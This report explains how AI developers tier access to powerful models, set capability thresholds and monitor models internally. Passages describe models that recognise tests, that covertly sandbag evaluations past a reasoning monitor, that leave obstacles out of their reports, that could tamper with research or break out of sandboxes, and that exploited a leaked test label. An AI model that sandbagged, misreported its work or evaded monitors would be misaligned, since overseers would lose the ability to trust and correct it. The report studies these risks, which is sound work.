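# Tiered deployment of near-human and slightly superhuman AI: restricted APIs, capacity limits and secure hardware

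## What tiered deployment is and where it came from

Tiered deployment means releasing a powerful AI model in steps, with different versions, limits and checks for different users, while the model stays on machines that its developer controls. For example, a security firm whose identity the developer has checked may get a version that helps it attack its own test systems, while a subscriber to the same company's chatbot gets one that refuses such work. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, began releasing their strongest models this way in 2026, chiefly because those models had become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The practice dates back to 2019, when it began with a text generator that OpenAI thought too risky to publish whole.

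### Weights, APIs and access tiers

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change its behavior. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers charge by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs 8 dollars per million tokens read and 40 dollars per million written, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

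Most users of such models never have a copy of the weights. They send requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. As safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse some requests, runs classifiers (smaller programs that read requests and answers and flag or block dangerous ones), and monitors what accounts do. An access tier is a group of users who get the same version of the model with the same safeguards and limits.

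Because the developer keeps the weights, it can change the terms of access at any time. It can add a classifier, lower a quota, replace the model or close an account, and these changes apply from a user's next request. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer cannot recall it, and the holder can retrain it to drop its refusals or send it to others. In *Structured Access*, the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) attributed this difference to the fact that software, including model weights, is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without owning it. He compared hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

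In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from the public and halted the rollout of its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, but some organisations kept working with an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, as Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, named Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among those that kept access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not have access. Anthropic could decide access customer by customer because the models ran on hosted machines. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of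 Generative AI Release*, recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, after which the company could no longer decide who ran the model.

### The ladder of tiers and the four controls

The narrowest tier is the developer's own staff, who use a new model for real work, often before anyone outside the company has seen it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on this internal deployment. Infobae reported that OpenAI tested how GPT-6.2 Astra behaved before expanding its staff's use of the model in Codex, its programming tool. It also first built a central system called Control Room, which monitors the model's tasks and can stop them, according to the same report.

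Outside evaluators and government institutes come next. They test models before release, but mostly at the developer's invitation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time the UK's AI Security Institute had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Vetted partners form the third tier. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers a specialised model to people and organisations that defend computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reserved reduced refusals for Daybreak Red, a smaller group within the programme.

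Paying customers get access after the partners, and the free public gets it after them. On its first day, GPT-6.2 Astra was available on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans; Infobae lists no free plan among them. The widest tier is a release of the weights for anyone to download. This also ends the developer's control over all the other tiers, because a vetted partner and a stranger can now run the same file.

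Releases do not always move up through these tiers in order. A government can be in several tiers at once, with one agency testing a model, another using it to defend its networks and a third deciding who may have it. The June order moved Fable 5 to a lower tier within days.

Developers distinguish tiers by varying who can use the model, what it will do for them, how much they may run, and where it runs. Anthropic's 2026 releases include an example of each. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) describes limits on both who can use a model and where it runs. Security teams at American public bodies apply through a verification programme and then use Claude Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a region of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that accepts work subject to American arms-export rules.

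The second control, what the model will do, separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When one of these is triggered, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same launch included the third control, a limit on use. After an introductory period, subscribers had to buy credits for Fable 5 in advance and could spend at most 2,000 US dollars' worth a day. Anthropic made Fable 5's return to ordinary subscriptions conditional on having enough capacity, so limits on use can come from a shortage of computers as well as from caution.

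### What "near-human and slightly superhuman" means

The models that led developers to adopt tiered deployment are hard to place on a single scale of ability. In this report, "near-human and slightly superhuman" describes systems that match skilled people on many tasks, beat the best of them on some and still fail at others.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to a statement by Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation on OpenAI's page for the model. The foundation runs the test, so the figure is more credible than one from a developer's own benchmark, although a statement chosen for a product page is likely to be favourable.

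The other results concern computer security and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave the model vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. The model got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reported. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without any permissions. In the same evaluation, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

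None of these security figures comes with a score for human experts on the same tasks, so the evidence that the ability is superhuman is indirect. The people who maintain the software had missed the flaws, and the work is fast. According to Anthropic, the consultancy Booz Allen says that one analyst using Claude Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, a job it would have expected to take a larger team several months. Both observations are consistent with a system that is faster and more thorough than most specialists but no cleverer than the best of them. The models also have more ordinary weaknesses. For example, when reporting on their work, the GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they ran into.

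A system in this range is awkward to release because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. To repair a flaw, a defender must first find it and often show that an attack works, which is also what an attacker needs to do. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" level of its own risk scale for cybersecurity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* explains that a model at that level, if it has suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Few people would argue for giving every anonymous account unconditional access to such a model.

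Withholding a powerful model also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic, some of the organisations in its earlier limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The participants counted these themselves, Anthropic published the figure as the model's seller, and the number of vulnerabilities repaired would matter more. But even if the true figure were a fraction of that, defenders outside the programme lacked a valuable tool. Partial restrictions have drawbacks too. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter defaults hamper some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than their predecessor for security tasks that its rules permit. A weaker model would avoid this trade-off because it could do little harm in anyone's hands.

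### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It was far from human level, producing a reasonable passage on familiar subjects about half the time, but OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version alongside *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

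In May 2019 OpenAI described its plan as a staged release: it would publish a family of models one size at a time and study the effects after each step. The smallest version had 117 million parameters. That month OpenAI published the second, with 345 million, and shared the two larger ones, with 762 million and 1.5 billion, with partners in AI and security research. (It later gave the two middle sizes as 355 and 774 million.) To decide when to take this step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, what use it had observed, and how soon others would build something similar. Within months, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented a comparable model, Grover, though they too withheld the large versions, as OpenAI noted in its six-month review.

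OpenAI published the full GPT-2 and its findings in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The second size scored 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain from the third size to the largest inclined OpenAI towards release. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

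That outcome may mean that the delay helped, or that the model was never dangerous enough to need one. OpenAI could not tell which, because once it had published a given size of the model, it could not observe what people did with their copies. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's own report judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. Shevlane was less impressed by restricting model size, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

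When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved users reach the model through a web page and an API. Its reasons included commercial motives and the fear of mass-produced disinformation. This gave OpenAI controls it had lacked with GPT-2. It sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could also see how customers used the model and cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* points out that outsiders could still study GPT-3 through the API, and that they tested the truthfulness of its answers and probed its biases.

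Shevlane generalised from GPT-3 to an approach he called structured access. He argued that a safeguard does little if users can remove it. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests but then publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that restricts how a model is used therefore also needs to restrict modifying and reproducing it. This includes indirect copying, in which a user collects the model's answers and trains a new model on them. A quota on queries is one defence against such copying.

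Shevlane argued that publishing only part of the technical information about a model cannot enable good uses while preventing harmful ones. Microsoft, for example, worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so it published the model without the final piece of code that turns its calculations into text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use. A developer that hosts its model can instead allow one request and refuse the next. It can also narrow what it offers or withdraw the model later, which is useful because a technology's harms often become clear only after it has spread too far to recall, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

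The scheme's weak point is that someone must decide who gets what access, and by default that is the company selling the service. Shevlane proposed addressing this through regulation or a neutral third party, but neither existed for GPT-3.

Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, ranked release methods on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and every other component. Her levels describe how a model is released, while the ladder above describes who gets access. A single model in 2026 can be released at several levels at once. Openness makes independent audits and research easier but control harder. Her survey of systems released between 2018 and 2022 found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially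 from large companies, tended to be closed. She also doubted that a developer could restrict a downloadable model to chosen people, since researchers share files within their circles.

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, examined how different kinds of harm vary along a similar gradient of access. IST concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens, while the risk of entrenching social bias goes up and down along the scale. The study drew on working groups, a survey and interviews, so its findings reflect what informed people expected rather than a count of incidents.

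These ideas reached the most capable models on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, instead of putting it on sale, gave it to a small set of partners under the name Project Glasswing. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model was general-purpose, similar to Anthropic's previous one, and that the company was holding it back because of its skill in security research. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* observed that Anthropic had never before published a model card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) for a model it was not selling, and that this one ran to 244 pages.

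OpenAI had held GPT-2 back because of what it predicted people might do with it. Anthropic could point to flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, and it delayed the release so that software makers could use the model to test their own products before attackers had anything like it, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported.

OpenAI soon responded with a plan to put more effort into checking who its users were and less into restricting what the model would do for them. It added tiers to its existing verification programme and gave the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer refusals for security work. About 40 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, while OpenAI spoke of admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But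 at first, only a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers got the new version.

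## How a capability is assigned to a tier

OpenAI and Anthropic follow written rules when they decide which models need which restrictions. OpenAI published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before any model had the abilities they cover. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will strengthen its protections. The developer names a harm, sets a threshold for it, tests the model against that threshold, and applies the safeguards and access rules for the level the model reaches. All of these steps require judgement, especially the testing.

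### From a named harm to a rule about access

The steps are easiest to follow for biological weapons, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the pass marks. OpenAI first identifies what stops people from causing the harm today. For novices, it thinks a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially skills that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Experts who want a new pathogen need original ideas and the ability to design it. OpenAI therefore sets two thresholds. A model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without a human.

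For the High threshold, OpenAI relies largely on question sets with pass marks taken from human experts, though it has also run some studies in real laboratories. One set has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The 36 virologists who tried it averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. On 60 questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, it scored 63.33%, below the pass mark of 80%, but it refused to answer many of them. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%. The model's true ability could lie anywhere between the two scores.

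By this count, GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests for High. It failed the fourth, on correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, scoring 45.37% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change its mind.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for Critical capability with four prediction tasks based on experimental data, such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. It also ran these tasks on a version of the model trained not to refuse. GPT-6 Astra missed every pass mark; its best score on the protein task was 0.40, and the pass mark was 0.60. These pass marks are less firmly established than those for High. OpenAI set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

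After testing, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. The table shows how OpenAI's thresholds have worked in practice.

| OpenAI threshold | Protection | Resulting access |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known severe threat | Training to refuse, blocking of dangerous answers, account bans | Public release, with dangerous topics restricted |
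| Biology and chemistry, Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or the full engineering cycle without a human | Still in preparation | OpenAI has not given this rating to GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models |
| Cybersecurity, High: the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found flaws and parts of attacks but could not work alone from end to end | Training to refuse, classifiers, later detection of misuse | Public release with safeguards |
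| Cybersecurity, Critical: either of the two conditions given below | Stronger versions of the same, monitoring that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions, and tighter security during development | Public release of a version that refuses advanced work; fewer refusals for vetted users |
| AI self-improvement, High: the ability to contribute to improving AI systems | Wider monitoring and stronger containment of internal training and testing | Release on paid plans |

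A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits of all severity levels for them. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to attack a system, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. The conditions reflect three disasters that OpenAI wants to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

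Models with the same rating can be available to different users. OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, but at first offered it only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported. ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra, which has the same rating. Access differed because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for the work that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses. The threshold determines how much protection a capability needs, and the developer can provide that protection by limiting either what the model does or who may use it.

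Other developers set different thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI research. In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, set out three levels for deciding whether it may publish them.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, before it had finished testing its forthcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firm conclusion about the model's level on 1 September, two days before the release.

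The first evidence came from automated benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each of 16 verified steps towards running its own code on the target, and full credit if it runs that code in any of five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, The Indian Express reported.

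In SRE-Bench, the model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four tries, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally. Nearly all of them involve flaws that nobody had previously reported. GPT-6 Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

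OpenAI's own security experts supervised the tests that most closely matched the wording of the threshold. They had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of a hardened operating system, using up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked the model to try again on that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

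OpenAI also brought in Irregular, whose FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, so the difficulty labels only loosely predicted the model's success. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

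That last finding does not clearly meet a threshold about "many hardened" systems. OpenAI's strongest evidence covers one browser and one operating system, and the threshold does not say how many count as many. A stricter reading might have left the model at High until it had beaten more targets. But OpenAI points out that test results are a lower bound, since users with more time or better tools may get more out of a model. Rating the model too high means extra refusals and delay, whereas rating it too low could give the public an attack tool. OpenAI's reading is the cautious one, and the supervised tests make it reasonable.

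### What changed with GPT-6.2

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, which costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. OpenAI rated both models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, eleven weeks after it first gave a model the Critical rating. Infobae reported that Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the test with recent browser flaws, and Sol in 50.5%.

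It is less clear how far GPT-6.2 Astra moved beyond GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building and expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about 15 hours and used 168 dollars' worth of tokens. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but more slowly and at greater cost, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI measured what the models can do without the safeguards that public users face, so subscribers may not be able to get the same results.

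By contrast, Irregular's tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that quotes the system card at length. The two results are compatible because on Zero Energy the later model mainly did faster and more cheaply what its predecessor could already do, and neither model has beaten the best-defended targets in Irregular's suite.

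In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. One of the tests used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78.05% of them, which was still below the pass mark. GPT-6.2 Astra later became the first model rated High in this category that OpenAI released to the public, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. thezvi pointed out a very large jump on another of the tests, in which the model has to shorten the training of a small language model.

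OpenAI is as worried here about its own laboratory as about its customers. A model that helps with research could alter test results or plant weaknesses in research software, and staff might then rely on that work when judging later models. The model might also get hold of passwords or model weights. The extra protections therefore apply largely to internal training and testing.

Anthropic dealt with the same risk by limiting how much Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gained, during training, in research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic says that the models perform roughly as well in those areas as its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and that their general programming ability did not suffer. If limiting an ability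 in training works reliably, the developer does not have to decide who may use it.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity, because recent models solve nearly everything in them, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology tests. A perfect score on ExploitBench may still help to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot show how far past it the model is, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

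OpenAI's rating scale also has no level above Critical, though thezvi suggests that perhaps there should be a fifth. A further gain in attacking ability therefore changes no rating and triggers no new requirement. OpenAI did tighten access when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, but its thresholds did not require it to.

Another weakness is contamination, where a model's training data included the test material or something close to it. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI conceded that the perfect score may be inflated and replaced ExploitBench with the test of 20 recent browser flaws, all made public after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on that test was 31.5%. ExploitBench takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, while the 31.5% is the share of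 attempts that fully succeeded, so the drop from 100% does not measure memorisation. The newer test is still better evidence. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

Test designers can also give answers away by accident. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. A label in the test software contained the words "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that only one was correct. OpenAI's newer biology tests use unpublished laboratory results from outside scientists, which no model should have seen. These tests will also need replacing once the results are published.

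The hardest problem to fix is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently afterwards. In capability tests, the danger is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can.

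OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without getting caught. When told to do so on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had a monitoring program read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but provides little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

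thezvi suspects that it already happens. OpenAI's own biology tests found little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a mixture of gains and losses. His best explanation is that the model noticed the tests and held back. That is possible, but the groups used different tests, and refusals alone can move a biology score by more than 20 points, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

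Sandbagging casts much more doubt on ratings that depend on a model failing tests than on ratings that depend on it succeeding. When OpenAI says that its models are below Critical in biology, it is relying on low scores, which a sandbagging model would also produce. The Critical rating in cybersecurity does not have this problem, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser.

Developers also grade their own models. OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the passing thresholds, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, while competing to sell the product. It publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards because, it says, the rest could help attackers. It can also change how a test is graded. OpenAI found that the public grader for one benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used, so it had another AI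 agent check the answers. It rightly reported the fault to the benchmark's maintainer, but few outsiders could have checked the new grades.

The developers reply by pointing to outside testing. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before release, including a version trained not to refuse, and recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, 57.8%. Anthropic had AISI, METR and Frontier Design test the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. These checks are somewhat credible because the testers publish findings that sometimes differ from the developer's. For example, OpenAI's test with recent browser flaws showed a large gain for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Irregular's showed none.

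But outside testers often have little time. AISI could not complete its planned study of how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Outside testers also only supply evidence, and the developer decides the rating. OpenAI rated its flagship model Critical even though this led to delays and more refusals, which suggests that it does not simply choose the convenient answer. When a developer rates a model too low, only an outside body with the power to overrule the rating could provide the same assurance.

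### A proposal to take the decision away from developers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, certify which tier a system belongs to, using criteria published by an international standards organisation. Tier 1, for learning, covers systems of deliberately limited ability, which anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as ability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use these, for approved purposes and with full records, and nobody may publish the weights.

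An evaluator would score a system separately on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. Each score points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model with modest capabilities could be placed in Tier 3 if it acts for long periods without supervision. A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so calling a powerful system educational would not move it down to Tier 1.

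Within its tier, each system has a maximum breadth of access, B, between 0 (no access) and 1 (anonymous download by anyone). B falls or stays the same as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and a better safety record can raise it. B reaches zero at a capability level, C_max, that Toh and Jain call the Capability Boundary. Above it, they argue, nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime, because humans could no longer control it effectively. Vetting users helps prevent misuse but does little to keep such a system under control.

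The rules would be stricter than current practice. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly fall into Tier 3, which admits only vetted organisations, yet OpenAI sells a safeguarded version to individual subscribers. Under the proposal, good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. OpenAI instead applies different safeguards to the same model for different users, and Toh and Jain do not show that this is less safe than their approach. Their main evidence is that other researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under 200 dollars. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it has no bearing on how many people may use a hosted one.

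Toh and Jain state the principle mathematically but do not test it. They give no value for C_max and no way to calculate B for a real system, and they describe their curves as illustrative rather than measured. An institute that adopted the scheme would still have to use the same dangerous-capability tests as the developers, with the same problems of saturation, contamination and models that recognise when they are being tested. The Capability Boundary would be especially hard to apply, because evaluators would have to identify a system beyond human control before anyone had finished building it. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the science of evaluation is young, that restricting the frontier concentrates power in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway. They expect the scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to stop it.

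## Testing and use inside the laboratory before release

The first tier is the developer's own staff and its automated agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Both often use the newest version with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI's employees, for example, can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

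Vetting customers and capping their usage does not limit what a model might do on its own while it works for its developer. After Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* described a debate inside the companies over whether to keep such models internal. Some people argued that development should stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

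### OpenAI's three stages and four layers

On 18 November 2026, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) how it controls a model before and after release. The process has three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it.

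Four layers of protection apply throughout: alignment (getting the model to behave as people intend), sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone.

During research, OpenAI does not yet know how far it can trust a model, so it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. The sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the task from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts off the whole cluster of machines from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold against systems as capable as those inside.

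A fully isolated model is of little use to staff, so OpenAI loosens the sandbox for internal deployment. It then depends more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. It watches particularly for models that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations, IT之家 reported. Alignment and system-level safeguards also matter more in external deployment, where the model also has wider access.

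OpenAI relies most on alignment when a model can do the most, although alignment is hard to measure. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation. In one study, it found that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help OpenAI choose between two models, but they may misrepresent how often either will misbehave.

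NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI monitors frontier training runs and employees' use of Codex. An AI reviewer reads the model's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and human responders can then step in. A long turn can go unreviewed for some time, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

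A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. All the reviewers belong to OpenAI or the foundation.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. These documents would be based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to assess risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft. In the meantime, OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according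 to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

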